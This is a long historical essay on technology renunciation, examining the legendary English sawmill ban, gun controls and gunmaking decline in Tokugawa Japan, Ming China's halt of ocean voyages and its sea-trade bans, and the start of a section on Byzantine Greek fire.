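Cooney (1991), in *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills*, traced the belief that Parliament had banned sawmills to reference books. The *Builder's Dictionary* of 1734 said that sawmills had recently begun to appear in England, but that Parliament had prohibited them because they would ruin the sawyers' families. Later works repeated this in very similar words, one as late as 1819–20. Bowett (2008), in *London's First Commercial Sawmill*, quotes nearly the same sentence from Richard Neve's 1726 dictionary, so the story may be slightly older, although Cooney had found nothing on the subject in that dictionary. In 1768 Robert Dossie,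 a member of the Society of Arts, which was promoting sawmills, wrote that "There never was any such act of parliament". Cooney searched the parliamentary journals and an index of statutes and found no such act either, though a fire in 1834 had destroyed some of the records. The only state action he could find was an order by Charles I in 1635 against a single wind-powered mill.

An imaginary law can deter investors as well as a real one, and Dossie thought the supposed ban on sawmills was perhaps the main reason for the lack of them. He also blamed the sawyers' hostility and the cost. The events of 1768 and 1769 are a fair test of his opinion. In 1768 a mob led by sawyers damaged a new mill at Limehouse in London. In 1769 Parliament awarded its owner £2,000 and made it a felony to damage sawmills. Nobody who followed these events could have thought that sawmills were illegal, yet Cooney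 finds little sign of them spreading before the 1820s, when steam power took over. Cooney adds in a follow-up article, *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills* (1998), that by 1795 the Limehouse mill had stood idle for many years.

Bowett is more optimistic about the new mills. Imports of sawn oak boards from Holland fell by more than half between 1760 and 1770, while log imports grew, and those logs had to be sawn after they arrived. But men with handsaws could have done it, and Bowett himself gives part of the credit to new import duties in 1787.

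Cost explains more of the delay than the supposed ban does. Dutch windmills could saw in four or five days what took sixty days by hand, and for most of the century importing their boards was cheaper than importing logs and paying English sawyers. In Scotland, where timber could float down the River Spey, a London company had at least 20 sawmills by 1735, a year after the dictionary reported the ban. A rumour about English law may not have worried investors in Scotland, but the mills show that Londoners would pay for sawmills where timber was cheap to move. The belief in a ban also cannot explain "centuries" of delay, because it first appears in print in 1726, while records of sawmills on the Continent go back to the early fourteenth century. The English case was mostly non-adoption, and the supposed ban made it somewhat worse.

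### What each kind of evidence can show

*The text of a decree* shows what a ruler wanted, when, and from whom. The significance of a missing text depends on how complete the archive is. Cooney could search a nearly continuous series of parliamentary journals for the years when the ban would have passed, so finding nothing there is strong evidence that it never did. Finding no Ottoman edict from 1483 means little, because the regular series of registers of the sultans' orders begins only in the 1550s.

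Rulers often issued the same order more than once, which usually means people were disobeying it. In Perrin's account, the shogunate told its gunsmiths to work in Nagahama in 1607 and had to call them back in 1609. But a new ruler may renew his predecessor's laws as a formality. Harsher penalties or complaints about offenders in the later version are better signs of disobedience than repetition alone.

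*Production counts* can show that output fell and roughly when, but not why. They also cover only what officials dealt with directly. British customs officers recorded boards and logs, so Bowett has to infer the number of sawmills from the timber trade. A register of licensed workshops omits unlicensed ones, so a fall in the number registered may mean only that craftsmen kept working without a licence.

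A confiscation list is the best proof of enforcement among these records, because officials had to collect the goods. It also proves that people still owned them. The total is a minimum for how many existed, and without a second list from later years, a historian can't tell whether the officials took nearly everything or a small fraction.

*Surviving objects* prove that people knew how to make something, but a wheeled clay cat reveals little about whether they used wheels for transport. Durable materials also survive better than wood or cloth. Maas's *No True Scotland*, on criticalmaas, uses the historian Benjamin Breen's example of wooden towers built near modern Peshawar in the second century. They were taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning eventually burned them down completely.

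*Foreign visitors' reports* are most useful when the thing in question is large and public. The French traveller Volney wrote in the 1780s that one did not see a single cart or wagon in all of Syria, and anyone travelling by road would notice carts. Rodgers, the American officer who thought the people of Tanegashima hardly knew firearms, had a much harder judgement to make, because a farmer can keep a gun indoors. Even Volney's report shows only that carts had gone by his time, and working out when they disappeared depends on older texts and the Arabic vocabulary.

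### Why nobody can simply count the cases

Bulliet called proving that something did not exist "every historian's nightmare", because evidence of it may still turn up. Economists faced this problem when they compiled a dataset of the technologies each country had in 1500. They were most confident that a technology was absent when a source said so outright. Otherwise they looked for a later date of introduction and counted the technology as absent before then. They recorded Ethiopia and Morocco as having no wheeled transport only because they could not find enough documentation to make an educated guess.

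Their rules for filling gaps are reasonable for measuring development but could hide restraint. Where they could not document a technology in a country, they assumed it had spread there if a neighbouring trading partner had it. A ruler who kept out his neighbour's invention could therefore appear in the dataset as having adopted it. They also assumed that any country with heavily armed warships had every lesser weapon, so a naval power that had renounced one of those weapons would be recorded as having it.

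Two opposite errors distort any list of renunciations. Legends make the list too long. A compiler who trusts them will include the sultans' ban on printing, Parliament's ban on sawmills, and probably Tiberius's glass. Researchers can correct this error by checking each case.

The opposite error is to forget technologies that somebody considered and dropped. Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that the known cases may therefore be an undercount. His argument is strongest for projects that never got beyond a plan, since these leave no workshops or worn-out tools to find. It is weaker for technologies in wide use, though historians can overlook a great deal even then. The Middle East gave up the cart across thousands of miles, and Bulliet found that scholars had paid little attention to the change. The supposed printing ban became much more famous, perhaps because no sultan or pope was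 involved in the cart's disappearance.

Nobody knows how large the second error is, so there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Maas's argument is a good reason to distrust a low count of past restraint, but it does not identify the missing cases.

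## Whether state orders caused the decline of guns in Tokugawa Japan

Tokugawa guns are far better documented than the vanished carts of the Middle East or the bone tools of Tasmania. Historians can compare dated edicts with confiscation lists, village registers and gunsmiths' order books. These records support Perrin's account of the gunsmiths, who lost most of their work between the 1650s and the 1690s. But he attributed the decline mainly to the order of 1607, which came too early to explain that loss. The guns themselves also remained in farmhouses and castles all over the country.

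### A century of orders

Hideyoshi's sword hunt of 1588 took few guns. Firearms appear in the order's first article, but as Enomoto points out, the second mentions only long and short swords, and other orders let villagers keep guns for shooting boar and deer. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) quotes a list of weapons collected in Kaga province: 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. Another list, from Senboku in 1590, records 26 guns and nearly 3,000 blades. Villagers may have hidden their guns, but collectors intent on finding them would probably have taken more.

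The order of 1607 concerned gunsmiths whom writers following Perrin place in Nagahama and Japanese historians place in Kunitomo. These are the same smiths, since Kunitomo was a village in Ōmi province that is now part of the city of Nagahama, according to *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶* (Yabuta 藪田, 2023), a study of the smiths of Sakai. Galindo García adds to Perrin's account that the shogunate also forbade the smiths to travel to other provinces or share their methods.

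The evidence for these early controls is weaker than their fame suggests. *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, a student thesis on Kunitomo by Murase (村瀬), discusses a letter dated 1608 in which a Tokugawa official calls the smiths back to the village and promises them stipends. This letter is probably the source for the recall that Perrin dates to 1609. It survives only in papers that a leading gunmaking family submitted to the lord of Hikone in 1812, with a note that the original was lost. The family was then defending its authority over the other smiths, and Murase thinks somebody forged the letter for that purpose.

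Even if the letter is genuine, it does not show a government turning against guns, because it tells the smiths to return home and finish, as fast as they can, the guns that Tokugawa Ieyasu, the first Tokugawa shogun, had already ordered. Hideyoshi's heir still held Osaka castle, and Kunitomo's smiths went on to make and repair guns for the armies that besieged it in 1614 and 1615. A ruler preparing for war had good reason to keep his gunsmiths in one place and away from other customers.

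In Murase's account, the gunsmiths also gave up a stipend to get work, whereas Perrin describes them as accepting a pension for doing nothing. In 1615 the shogunate granted the village 174 koku of rice (a koku was roughly what one person ate in a year), and the smiths' leaders kept 90 koku. The ordinary smiths asked for orders instead. After a first refusal, the leaders offered to give up the stipend, and the shogunate agreed to take 580 koku's worth of guns every year.

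The shogunate next put controls on gun owners, after the Shimabara rebellion and a later plot by *rōnin*, or masterless samurai, had made it afraid of armed drifters. In 1657 it issued edicts for the Kantō, the region around the shogun's capital, Edo, that let villagers use guns only to hunt in the mountains or to frighten animals away from crops. In 1661 it told lords and magistrates there to license hunters and confiscate all other guns. It had to repeat the licensing order in 1675, so some lords and magistrates had probably done little to enforce it.

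Tsunayoshi, shogun from 1680 to 1709, extended these rules to the whole country. In 1685 he forbade anyone to use a gun without the local lord's permission, and in 1687 he appointed a commissioner to find unregistered guns in the Kantō. The rules were among his "laws of compassion", which also protected dogs and abandoned children. Officials urged farmers to scare off boar with blanks and to bury any animal they killed instead of eating it.

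Foreign guns were easier to control. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and moved the Dutch to Dejima, an island in Nagasaki harbour, so lords could no longer import weapons without the shogunate's knowledge. From 1686, guards at 53 checkpoints on the main roads searched travellers heading into Edo for guns. They also looked for lords' wives and heirs leaving the city, where the shogun kept them as hostages.

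### What the gunsmiths' books record

Kunitomo was never the only place in Japan that made guns. Sakai, a merchant port near Osaka, had between 70 and 100 gunsmiths in the 1690s. Its magistrates kept a register of the guns that customers across Japan ordered from these smiths between 1652 and 1694. The last figure in the table comes from Yabuta's reading of this register, and the others come from Galindo García.

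| Period | Guns at Sakai | What the shogunate had recently done |
|---|---|---|
| 1620s | about 290 a year | Tied Kunitomo's smiths to its service |
| 1653 | 3,883 | Expelled the Portuguese (1639) |
| 1657 | 2,483 | Issued the Kantō edicts that year |
| 1660s | up to 2,500 a year | Told Kantō lords to license hunters (1661) |
| 1688–94 | fewer than 500 a year | Extended the rules nationwide (1685–87) |

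Galindo García gives two figures for Sakai around 1700, about five hundred guns and fewer than fifty, and credits both to the same book by Takehisa Udagawa, a historian of Japanese gunnery. The register supports the higher figure, and the lower is probably a digit error. The register counts orders rather than finished guns, but orders had fallen by nearly nine-tenths since 1653, too large a drop for the difference to matter much. In the 1690s a Sakai workshop could expect five to seven orders a year. Yabuta grants that the title of Perrin's book, *Giving Up the Gun*, suits these figures.

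Sources disagree about how many guns the village of Kunitomo made. Galindo García reports 53 large guns and 334 small ones between 1625 and 1673, which would be eight guns a year from more than forty families. lupusyonderboy gives the same numbers as standing yearly orders from the government, 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next. This must be nearer the truth, because the shogunate bought far more guns than Galindo García's totals suggest. According to Murase, it ordered a hundred guns in 1633 alone and spent 501 ryō (gold coins) at Kunitomo in 1672. At eight guns a year, each would have cost over 60 ryō, while in 1751 nine Sakai smiths overhauled 150 guns for a total of 108 ryō. The shogunate's spending at Kunitomo later fell to 300 ryō a year and then to 200, and some of the smiths turned to metal inlay and fireworks.

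Repair work sustained the gun trade in the early eighteenth century. A list the Sakai guild drew up for officials covers sixteen years between 1708 and 1742. Yabuta finds new guns in only four of those years, 40 or 50 at a time, but orders to repair between 50 and 100 guns are common. The lords of Takatori, a small domain near Nara, sent 349 guns for repair over four of the years listed. They evidently still expected their guns to work a century after the last siege of Osaka.

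### Guns in the villages

Villagers had more guns than Perrin imagined, and often more than the warriors who governed them. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had over 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. Enomoto also cites counts from the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, where villagers owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The number rose by a third during the years of the Shimabara rebellion, when a shogunate bent on disarming commoners would have acted. After the rebellion, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate then replaced him, and in 1639 the new lord returned the guns.

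Tsunayoshi's inspectors confiscated many guns. Galindo García reports that at Matsumoto they examined 1,040 and confiscated 500. Of the rest, 439 were for frightening animals, 87 for hunting and only 14 for self-defence. In Kishū, a large domain south of Osaka, officials confiscated 8,013 guns and left villagers with 6,994. In Owari they confiscated 3,080 and left 2,780. The Matsumoto total matches Enomoto's for 1687, so these surveys were probably part of that year's inspection.

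In all three domains, the authorities took roughly half of the villagers' guns and licensed the rest. This is the best evidence that the shogunate suppressed guns, and it is much stronger than Perrin's evidence for 1607. But the authorities were suppressing unlicensed ownership, and after the inspections Matsumoto's villagers still had more than twice as many guns as its warriors.

The number of licensed guns also increased again in some places. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, on the southern island of Kyushu, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and by 1836 there were 586. The usual estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in the whole country at any one time is based on the number of samurai. It could easily be too low, because villagers often had more guns than samurai did.

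### Orders, peace and new uses

According to lupusyonderboy's summary, Astroth argues that state controls on smiths and foreign trade stopped the lords from getting guns at home or abroad. With its rivals unarmed, the shogunate "had no need to produce firearms itself".

The argument that state orders caused the decline is weakest for the early Tokugawa period. Gun orders at Sakai rose more than tenfold between the 1620s and 1653, so the rule of 1607 cannot have suppressed gunmaking. Lords were among Sakai's main customers, and the shogunate required them to keep arsenals. In 1633, for instance, the lord of Mibu had to store 80 guns for use in the shogun's wars.

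The later edicts fit the timing better. Galindo García cites the historian Manabu Tsukamoto, who found that production fell most steeply at the end of the 1660s and early 1670s, after the first licensing rules, and around 1700, after Tsunayoshi's. Licensing must have hurt the big workshops, because Kunitomo's smiths could not accept private commissions until 1731 and Sakai's could not make guns for farmers and hunters until 1746. But orders at Sakai had already dropped by more than a third between 1653 and 1657, before the first Kantō edict could have had much effect. They then held up through most of the 1660s, and the number of legally registered guns peaked in 1666 and 1667. The shogunate may at first have encouraged people to buy guns by recognizing hunting and crop protection as lawful uses.

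Totman and Peter Lorge, a historian of Asian warfare, blamed peace instead. Peace also came well before the decline, since Sakai's best recorded year was 38 years after the siege of Osaka and 15 years after the Shimabara rebellion. But its effect could have been delayed, because a matchlock can last for generations. Once the lords had filled their arsenals, they would have needed few new guns but many repairs, which is what the Sakai records show for the early eighteenth century.

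The period when the peace began to look less secure provides a better test. The papers of Inoue Sekiemon, a Sakai gunmaking family, record its orders from 1752 to 1871. The number of new guns rose from about 30 a year to more than 200 by the early 1840s, and the family's shopfront grew from 12 metres to 35. Yabuta attributes the recovery to the shogunate's encouragement of military training from the late 1780s and to alarm about Russian ships. By 1842, Sakai's nineteen remaining gunmaking houses supplied 239 lords and other high-ranking vassals.

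The controls were in place throughout this recovery, and the numbers survive because the family had to report its orders to the magistrate. The permission of 1746 explains why farmers and hunters bought more guns from Sakai, but not why warriors did. Demand from warriors rose and fell with the prospect of war, as Hoffman's model predicts, so peace better explains most of the decline in military guns. The edicts of 1657 to 1687 probably explain much of the decline in lawful sales to villagers.

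Neither explanation accounts for why people with so many guns so rarely shot at each other. Tsukamoto and David Howell, the historian who rejected Perrin's account in 2009, look at what the guns were for. In the villages a gun became a farm tool. Legally, the farmer who used it was borrowing it from his lord, and the village kept watch over him. Enomoto cites a man whose neighbours refused to let him keep his gun for another year because they thought him selfish.

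The threat of punishment also helped. A 1610 order forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in disputes over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that did. When villagers protested against their lords, they fired guns only as signals, and the lords generally did not fire on them. Historians interpret this as a tacit agreement. Lords risked losing their legitimacy if they shot their own farmers, and farmers who wanted lower taxes did not want to start a war.

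Warriors meanwhile turned the gun into an object of ceremony. According to Galindo García, eight schools produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621. From 1620 the shogun's New Year celebrations included a ritual salvo, and gunners marched at the head of the lords' processions to Edo. Ieyasu was famous for his marksmanship. Warriors made the gun respectable by giving it schools, secret teachings and ornament like those of the sword. This is strong evidence against Perrin's claim that samurai turned away from the gun because it was graceless and foreign.

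The change in how guns were used resulted from both peace and the licensing rules, so it hardly competes with them as an explanation. In peacetime, lords used their guns largely for parades, and the licensing rules defined villagers' guns as tools. This change helps explain why neither kind of gun improved much, since farmers needed a loud bang to scare boar and lords wanted inlay for display. Villagers also usually passed on a licensed gun together with its licence, so they had no reason to replace it until it broke.

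### Evasion

Lords and villagers both got around the controls. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* (2022), a text Japan's tourism ministry prepared for visitors to Matsumoto, describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking, then set up a hidden gun works in his domain that kept producing until the nineteenth century. The text cites no source, so it is weaker evidence than the Sakai registers. But Sendai was rich and far from Edo, and its lord would have had good reason not to depend on workshops that reported to the shogun.

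Villagers bought *kakushi teppō*, or hidden guns, which people made or resold without a licence. The shogunate's own rules encouraged this trade, because farmers needed guns for new fields at the edge of the forest, but permission was slow and the big workshops could not sell to them freely. By the time the shogunate relaxed the rules for Kunitomo and Sakai, local smiths had taken many of their customers. Sakai's order books therefore exaggerate the fall in gunmaking across the country, though nobody can say by how much.

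In the late 1830s inspectors searched the Kantō for these guns. According to Koichi Takei, whose work on domain records helped to refute Perrin, they found hidden guns in 498 villages, more than half of them in the mountainous province of Shimotsuke. The inspectors generally offered to register the guns and promised not to punish their owners. Most of the guns were for protecting crops, not for robbery or revolt.

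This leniency was typical of how the shogunate governed. Galindo García explains that a lord could adapt or neglect an edict in his own domain as long as he appeared obedient and no disorder was visible from outside. The shogun was a hegemon, but to enforce his rules he depended on some of the lords whose power he wanted to limit.

Officials paid closer attention when a lord seemed to be buying in bulk. In 1743 the shogun's governor of Osaka castle heard that the lord of Himeji had ordered 800 new guns from two Sakai smiths. He had the smiths questioned, and they showed that the order was for 250 repairs. From then on the two had to submit a written statement for any order of 50 guns or more. Yabuta suggests that the Inoue family began keeping its order book in 1752 because of this incident.

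### What Japan gave up

Japan kept its guns but ended open trade in them. Before 1600, warlords bought guns wherever they could and rewarded smiths who made better ones. Under the Tokugawa, smiths in Sakai had to report orders for heavy guns to the magistrate immediately and orders for lighter guns every month. Farmers needed a licence for a gun, and nobody could import weapons privately.

Japan also gave up most of the improvement in guns that had come with war. The Japanese knew of the flintlock by 1643, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities. No order against them appears in the record, and for the most part the Japanese simply did not adopt them. According to the wiki Samurai Archives, Japanese smiths occasionally made flintlocks, and shooters may have preferred the matchlock because it had less recoil. An army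 that expects to fight in the rain or at close quarters has good reason to want a flintlock, but a hunter with a reliable matchlock can manage without one.

The shogunate did suppress one improvement, a better air gun. In 1818 Kunitomo Ikkansai, a smith from the village, repaired a broken air gun that the Dutch had given to the Tokugawa family, and the following year he built an improved version. According to Murase, a lord who tried it wanted to prevent rumours about it because the shogunate might ban it. The shogunate banned it in 1820, and Ikkansai made only fourteen before he went home. The ban shows that officials could stop a promising weapon when only one craftsman knew how to make it, which was never true of the matchlock.

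Japanese guns also continued to improve in some ways. According to MLIT, Kunitomo's barrels became lighter over the years and its smiths began using screws in their locks. By the 1840s the Inoue family was making more large-calibre guns, including some that fired balls of about 375 grams. These were useful changes to an old design, but by then European armies were replacing even the flintlock.

### Rearming too late

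The shogunate had warning that its weapons were out of date. In 1841 Takashima Shūhan, an expert on western gunnery, demonstrated European guns and drill near Edo, and the following year the scholar Sakuma Shōzan reported that the capital's coastal defences were poor. Tokugawa Nariaki, a senior member of the ruling family, tried to raise money for new weapons and failed. The shogunate could not afford to rearm the country on its own, so it had to let the domains rearm, at the risk that they would turn their guns on it.

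The old gunmakers were little help. Murase finds that government orders to Kunitomo dried up after 1851, and that hardly any of its smiths studied western guns even after Perry's arrival. Those who eventually tried to copy them could not make enough of them or make them cheaply enough. Sakai was busier, with orders for more than 1,500 guns in the early 1860s, but most of its customers were still buying matchlocks. From 1865 they switched to imported muskets and rifles, and Sakai's trade collapsed.

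Domains that had bought foreign guns helped overthrow the shogunate in 1868. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (Howell, 2024) describes the war as the country's first large-scale conflict in two centuries. In 1872, twenty-two Kunitomo gunsmiths petitioned the new government to let them stay in business because they had no other way to earn a living. The government agreed the following year, provided they made only hunting guns.

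## Whether Ming China suppressed ocean-going ships

The Tokugawa shogunate had to control guns that mostly belonged to lords and villagers, but China's most famous ships belonged to the Ming emperor, so the court could end their voyages by keeping them in port. The decision to do so was separate from the Ming bans on private sea trade, though writers often treat the two as a single retreat from the ocean. The first ban came in 1371, thirty-four years before the first great voyage, and it was still in force while the fleets were at sea.

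### The end of the great voyages

Zheng He, a eunuch of the imperial household, led seven expeditions between 1405 and 1433. According to *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans*, a typical fleet had over 300 vessels and carried more than 28,000 people. The court halted the voyages twice before ending them for good.

| Year | Emperor | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1421 | Yongle, after lightning burned down his new palace halls and officials blamed his policies | Halt |
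| Early 1424 | Yongle, with leading critics in prison | New voyage |
| Later in 1424 | Hongxi, who owed his throne to the civil officials | Halt |
| 1430 | Xuande, a forceful ruler like Yongle, after the death of the finance minister who had opposed the voyages | New voyage |
| 1435 | Zhengtong, aged eight, with officials governing for him | Final halt |

In 1435 officials abolished the post of commandant of sea-going vessels and dismissed its troops. They also ordered ships broken up or rebuilt as boats that could not sail the deep sea, though the court annals record this order only for the coastal province of Zhejiang. The government of neighbouring Fujian still had ships in 1439, when the court gave one to envoys from the Ryukyu Islands, and in 1447 the state built a vessel to take envoys home to Java. China therefore kept the ability to build ocean-going ships for at least a dozen years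 after the voyages ended, contrary to the claim that it lost this ability when they stopped.

Historians most often explain the decision by cost. Officials complained that the voyages drained the country, but the fleets took a fairly small share of a budget that also paid for a new capital, the Grand Canal and five campaigns against the Mongols. The court may have made gross profits of 700 per cent or more on the pepper the fleets brought back. The officials' real grievance was that they had to fund the voyages from taxes while the eunuchs kept the proceeds for the emperor.

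The officials' next actions support this explanation. Within two years of taking power, they had audited the palace, taken the treasuries from the eunuchs and put the emperor on a fixed allowance equal to 15 per cent of the tax grain. They were reclaiming control of public money, and the voyages had been one of the ways the emperor bypassed them.

The Mongol threat explains the timing of the halt less well. Yongle fought the Mongols and sent out fleets in the same years. The worst defeat, in which the Mongols captured the emperor Zhengtong, came in 1449, fourteen years after the final halt. That defeat does help explain why nobody revived the voyages later.

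The Ming state thus renounced its own fleet. It issued no order in 1435 telling private shipbuilders to stop work.

### The story of the burned records

A popular story adds that officials destroyed the records of the voyages so that nobody could repeat them. Shi Cunlong 施存龍 (2010), a retired researcher from China's transport ministry, traced how the story grew. In the earliest version, from about 1530, a eunuch persuades the Chenghua emperor (r. 1465–1487) to ask the War Ministry for the old sailing routes. Liu Daxia, an official there, hides the files, and a clerk is beaten for failing to find them. Liu then tells the minister that the voyages wasted money and lives, and that the files ought to be destroyed even if they still exist. In 1617 another writer, Gu Qiyuan, wrote that Liu had actually burned them. By 2005 an article in the *People's Daily* was claiming that officials had burned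 the ships and the shipyard too.

Shi doubts that Liu even hid the files. The court annals and the official history report that Liu hid different papers, about an earlier war in Annam (now northern Vietnam), from a eunuch who wanted to invade again. A book from 1574 told both stories and noted how similar they were. *A Textual Research into the Files of Zheng He's Voyages to the Western Seas* also concludes that the files concerned Annam. Its Chinese abstract says that Liu hid them for a time, but its English abstract says he burned them. A chart of the sea route to foreign countries also survived, and a military encyclopedia presented to the throne in 1628 included it.

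Shi makes a strong case that officials did not burn the files, but he is less convincing when he argues that they did not hide them. He says the files would have been too bulky to conceal, but the eunuch in the story wanted only the routes. Shi also quotes a draft of the official history, which records that in 1475 the emperor ordered a search for the routes so that he could send out treasure ships, and that the War Ministry shelved the matter. Officials probably did block another voyage, which they could have done without burning the files.

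### The bans on private trade

The bans were an attempt at suppression, because they applied to the emperor's subjects. The Hongwu emperor, the dynasty's founder, forbade private sea trade in 1371, and Li Jinming 李金明 (2005) quotes his rule that not even a plank could enter the sea. Li attributes the ban to security. Hongwu was fighting the Mongols in the north and could not also fight the pirates raiding from Japan, whom supporters of his defeated rivals had fled overseas to join. Zurndorfer (2023), in *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia*, adds that he despised commerce and distrusted foreigners. He may also have wanted to keep coins and precious metals in the country while he introduced paper money.

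The legal alternative was tribute trade, in which foreign envoys brought the emperor gifts and received gifts and permission to trade in return. In 1372 Hongwu admitted the Ryukyu kingdom to this system, and Ryukyuan merchants began carrying goods between China, Japan and Southeast Asia. Zurndorfer finds that the pirate raids then subsided, so the ban worked best while people could get the same goods legally.

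Yongle enforced the ban strictly, which protected his own fleets from competition. After the voyages ended, the court had less reason to enforce the ban strictly, and coastal officials had good reason to want trade. In 1437 the court let people in one coastal region fish at sea, and fishing became a cover for smuggling. Piracy also grew, and in 1449 a rebel leader besieged Guangzhou with more than 300 ships. The court renewed the ban that year and again in 1459 and 1460.

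Ming restrictions on private overseas trade had little success. Most of the smuggling cases that the court punished up to 1529 involved local officials or military officers. A Korean shipwrecked in China in 1488 found that merchants in the south-eastern ports regularly sailed abroad and sold foreign goods openly. In 1509 the authorities in Guangzhou won permission to relax some restrictions on private trade and charge a 20 per cent duty on incoming cargo.

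The harshest rules, issued in 1550, set the death penalty for building large junks and selling them to foreigners, and for shipping banned goods such as weapons, coins and silk. This is the closest the Ming came to banning the ships themselves, and even here the offence was selling them abroad. The rule is also good evidence that private yards could still build large ships more than a century after Zheng He. Nobody built another fleet on his scale, but merchants shipping silk didn't need one.

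### Smugglers and pirates

By 1550 smuggling had grown into armed conflict. Rival Japanese missions had fought each other at the port of Ningbo in 1523, and China responded by banning all Japanese. Traders moved to the nearby island of Shuangyu, where they exchanged Japanese silver, discovered in the 1530s, for Chinese silk and porcelain. The Chinese called the armed traders and raiders *wokou*, or Japanese bandits, but Zurndorfer notes that most of them came from China. In the late 1540s the court sent the official Zhu Wan to wipe them out. He destroyed the base at Shuangyu, but local gentry who profited from the trade turned against him. He lost support for his campaign and killed himself.

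Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, tested whether the crackdown of 1550 to 1567 caused the piracy that followed. They used each coastal prefecture's suitability for making silk as a measure of how much trade it could have had. If the ban was turning merchants into pirates, attacks should have increased most in the places with the most trade to lose. They found that the increase was 1.3 times greater in the prefectures more suitable for silk. According to the Independent Institute's account of the study, attacks rose from about one a year to about thirty, and many of the pirates were former merchants who returned to trade after it became legal in 1567.

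The wealth of the silk districts cannot by itself explain a sudden increase in raids, because they were presumably rich before 1550 too. The comparison is less able to rule out other changes that affected the same places at the same time. Japanese silver and Portuguese buyers were raising the demand for silk, and Zurndorfer describes growing violence along the coast by the late 1540s, before the new penalties. *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates* names a shortage of money in circulation as a main cause alongside the ban. It is also unclear what ended the piracy, because the general Qi Jiguang was defeating the raiders in the early 1560s, shortly before the court legalized trade.

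Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Kung and Ma. Their main finding, that strict enforcement made piracy worse, is persuasive, but the ban probably does not account for the whole increase. It had existed since 1371, so it can explain a surge in the 1550s only in combination with stricter enforcement and a trade that had become much more valuable.

In 1567 the court allowed its subjects to trade overseas, within limits. Historians usually say the court was giving in to pressure from the coast. Lim, in *From Haijin to Kaihai*, argues instead that the court had been moving step by step towards limited legal trade as its own answer to the piracy. Lim's version makes the court look less helpless, but the court was still legalizing a trade it had failed to stop for two centuries.

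### Guns without a ban

Chinese guns also developed slowly for part of this period, which Andrade attributes to a lack of wars rather than a prohibition like the sea bans. In his reply to Hoffman, he dated the slow century from about 1450 to 1550. Sempa's review of Andrade's book *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) gives somewhat different dates, with warfare declining sharply after 1424 and rapid innovation resuming in 1522, when China fought the Portuguese. In the late fifteenth century, European armies introduced longer, lighter cannon that fired iron balls and could break down walls. Andrade points out that Europeans were fighting far more often than the Chinese.

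The later starting date suits his argument better, because 1449 brought both the Mongol disaster and the siege of Guangzhou. The slowdown may also have been mainly in cannon. Noordam (2026), in *The survival of the Chinese handgun in the late Ming, c. 1550–1644*, cites research by Li Bozhong showing that handguns kept improving before European models arrived. Noordam also notes that the early Ming government tightly centralized gunmaking, but that its control had loosened by the sixteenth century. The early control may have slowed innovation too, but it limited who could make guns, and the government's own army kept using them.

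Later Ming armies made a choice that looks even more like a rejection of new technology. They captured matchlocks from coastal raiders in the mid-sixteenth century, yet kept using an older handgun, often just a barrel on the end of a wooden stick. The matchlock was more accurate and had a longer range. The historian Kenneth Chase put the army's preference down to conservatism, but Noordam finds practical reasons for it in the officers' own manuals:

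- On the northern steppe, cold wind blew away the matchlock's burning cord and priming powder.
- One officer, Wang Minghe, warned that it overheated after three quick shots.
- The handgun was quicker to reload, which mattered when Mongol cavalry was charging.
- Soldiers could use it as a club or spear once the enemy reached them.

Habit also played some part. Qi Jiguang, who admired the matchlock, blamed the northern soldiers' attachment to the handgun on stupidity and impatience, and planned to arm half of his infantry gunners there with matchlocks and half with handguns. But officers who wanted matchlocks could get them. For a war against rebels in the south-west at the end of the century, the army ordered 1,500 matchlocks and 1,000 three-barrelled handguns. Matchlocks cost about 26 grams of silver each and the handguns about 15, though Noordam finds no officer who gave price as a reason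 for keeping the older weapon.

Ming designers also tried to combine the advantages of both. A manual printed in 1632 shows a matchlock that loaded from the rear and took a bayonet, some years before the first record of soldiers using bayonets in Europe. An army that had turned against new guns is unlikely to have produced such a design. The Ming adopted the matchlock except where the handgun worked better.

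### One purse and many harbours

The great fleet depended on the emperor's money, so once the officials controlled it, they could stop a voyage by refusing to pay. Neither a eunuch's request for a new buying expedition in 1459 nor the emperor's inquiry in 1475 led to a voyage. China had no second court that might have paid instead, so Diamond's comparison with Columbus holds for expeditions of this kind.

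Private trade had no such chokepoint. A merchant needed a ship, a cargo and a local official willing to ignore the trade, all of which were easy to find along the coast. Even Portuguese traders, whom China had expelled in 1522, found an official to help them. In the early 1550s Wang Bo, who was responsible for policing the sea off Guangdong, agreed to let them trade at Guangzhou in return for a 20 per cent duty and 500 taels of silver a year. He advised them to pose as envoys from Siam so that Beijing would not interfere. They settled at Macao in 1557, and Zurndorfer finds that administrators outside the Guangzhou government did not realize what was happening there until the 1560s.

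## Whether a state could keep a weapon from its rivals

In 1550, Ming officials forbade merchants to ship weapons abroad, but the emperor's own armies went on using them. To deny a weapon to others through secrecy or export bans, a ruler needs the same control over workshops, materials and experts as he would need to suppress it. A ruler who could keep a weapon from his rivals could also safely hold back on it himself.

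### How Byzantium guarded Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that sailors of the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire, sprayed at enemy ships. They first used it in the 670s, when Arab fleets threatened the capital, Constantinople. Kokoszko and Leszka's *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire* describes how it probably worked. The crew heated the liquid in a sealed container, raised the pressure with a pump called a siphon, and lit the jet as it left a swivelling nozzle. The flame reached about 15 metres. Most historians now think the liquid was petroleum thickened with resin. The Byzantines could collect petroleum from natural seeps near the Black Sea.

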